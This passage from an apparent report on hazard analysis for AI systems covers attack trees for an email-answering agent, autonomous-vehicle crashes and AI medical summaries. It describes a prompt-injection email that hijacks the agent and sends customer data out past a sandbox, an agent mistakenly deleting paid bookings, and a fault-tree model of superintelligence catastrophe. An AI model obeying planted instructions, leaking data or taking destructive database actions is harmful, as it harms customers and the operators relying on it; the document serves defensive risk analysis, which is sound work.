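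A missed image doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the camera takes ten images a second. SMIRK braked in all 25 main pedestrian tests but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. The road worker, like the scanned letters on the ward, is a new way for a listed hazard to occur. A simulator is a poor place to look for entirely new kinds of hazard. Borg and colleagues write that nothing appears in their scenes unless they add it.

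### Attack trees for an AI agent

Language models increasingly work as agents, which can run programs and send messages without waiting for approval. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) drew attack trees for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works this way. They imagined a developer who runs a booking website and lets the agent answer customers' emails.

The analysts first listed seven assets, such as the customer database. For each one, they considered what would happen if someone read it, altered it or made it unavailable. This gave them nine harmful outcomes, and each became the top of a tree. They filled in the branches using public catalogues of known attacks and a diagram of how data moves through the system.

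One tree concerns a customer who sends an email with hidden instructions to the agent, much like the letter in the ward's attack tree. To steal other customers' records, the attacker has to take control of the agent and also get the data out. The analysts score each route from 1 (low likelihood) to 3 (high). They take the easiest route to each of these two objectives, and then the lower of the two scores, because the attacker needs both:

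likelihood = min(easiest way to control the agent, easiest way to get data out)

risk = likelihood × impact

With no protection, both scores are 3 and the impact is 3, so the risk is 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network access, leaves the risk at 9 because the agent sends emails and chat messages from outside the sandbox, and the attacker can still use those routes. If the developer also restricts who can receive the agent's emails and removes links that could carry data, the second score falls to 1 and the risk to 3.

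This could surprise a developer who had relied on the sandbox. The attack was not new, since Van hamme and colleagues followed a published demonstration. They also could not ask a developer what he already knew, because there was no real developer.

Another of their trees has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid" and deletes every old booking, including those that customers have paid for. An analyst who begins with an attacker's goal would probably never reach this accident. The researchers found it because they used a standard American list of threat sources, which has an entry for accidents. This checklist led them to the kind of hazard that reviewers had found missing from DeepMind's argument about scheming.

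Van hamme and colleagues concede that a tree can be no more complete than the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues. They add that when someone discovers a new attack, the tree makes it easy to see which outcomes the attack affects. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which also uses trees, notes that nobody has proposed a systematic way to identify what should go in them.

Software can do some of the searching. In *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), a program takes facts about a group of agents and rules about how weaknesses combine, then generates a graph of possible attacks. Such a program might find a long route through several agents that no person had traced, but each step would still have to follow from a weakness or rule that somebody had entered.

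The choice of what to analyse can matter more than the method. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. It finds, for example, that the tool might email a report before anyone has resolved the errors in it. The paper says classical STPA never raises such hazards, but it found them using STPA's usual four types of unsafe action. Earlier analysts had apparently not thought to examine the tool.

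### Fault trees for a catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree to model how an AI far more capable than people could cause a disaster. Writers had feared the tree's top event for decades. No such AI existed, so there was no hazard log to compare with the tree and no engineers to ask.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analyses of AI catastrophe are generally meant to turn abstract concerns into more structured descriptions of how harm could occur. This mostly documents known fears, though it can also show where a single precaution would block several routes to disaster. However, the paper says these analyses are hard to use directly for choosing precautions or setting limits on risk.

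### What doctors noticed in AI summaries

Products like the ward's summariser are already in use, and doctors have found problems by reading the summaries. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians. The physicians mostly liked the summaries, and the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented information.

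In one case, a summary called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" when it was moderate, which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The ward's hazard log has no entry for this error. A project team might have predicted it with a HAZOP, but the physicians needed only the summary and the notes to find it.

Published research would have given a team little help in finding such hazards. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review, found that only six studies (20%) had analysed failures and only one had examined risks to patients.

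### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Accidents are a distorted sample for AI products, as they are for aircraft, but each one can still show what a particular analysis got wrong. The answer depends on what the hazard log contained the day before:

| Entry in the log | Example on the ward | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | A stopped blood thinner | The search for hazards |
| Listed, but rated too low | An invented dosage, rated minor because "doctors will notice" | The assessment |
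| Listed and rated correctly | An invented dosage that gets past the blocking software | The control |

Only the first row is a failure to find a hazard.

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi struck her too, stopped, then moved again and dragged her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, analyses the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned and a technical report on the causes.

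The taxi moved the second time because it was programmed to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a crash, which was supposed to make everyone safer, and it did not detect that a person was underneath. A shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), describes how the software had failed to recognise that the other car was about to hit her, and then lost track of her. One of the taxi's cameras had her legs partly in view while the taxi was dragging her.

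Cruise's engineers must have listed collisions with pedestrians as a hazard, but it is unclear whether they also listed a taxi driving off with someone underneath. They may not have thought of it, may have considered it too unlikely to need its own protection, or may have relied on sensors that then failed to detect the pedestrian. The software's errors fit all three explanations, and outsiders can't tell which is correct because Cruise's full safety case is not public.

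STPA would have prompted the engineers to consider when pulling over could be dangerous, though the right prompt is easy to pick out after the accident. Koopman suggests a simpler precaution, that the taxi stay where it is after hitting a pedestrian until a remote operator confirms that it may move. This would have helped even if nobody had imagined a person under the car, and it would also protect against some other post-crash hazards that a hazard log leaves out.

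The contractors who remotely assisted Cruise's taxis seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer this to the authorities. Outside investigators blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings.

### Waymo's cars in construction zones

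On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had driven into construction zones and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the state's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, which affected five of its areas.

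Waymo says that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, a car inside a closure is still a hazard, because it could kill someone depending on where the road crew is standing.

Waymo's full safety case is not public either, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had listed this hazard before the first incident. After one car had driven into a closure, Waymo almost certainly knew that others might. By the time of the later incidents, it had either underrated the danger or used a control that didn't work, and a better method of finding hazards would have made little difference. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

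Overall, by the company's own published comparisons, its cars have about 80% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers do.

Both the ban and this figure can be justified, because an average barely reflects one uncommon hazard. Suppose that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and that Waymo's cars had 200, which is 80% fewer. If the cars also hit and killed five road workers inside closures, in separate crashes, the total would rise to 205, still 79.5% fewer. Cars that enter closures without hitting anyone don't affect the figure.
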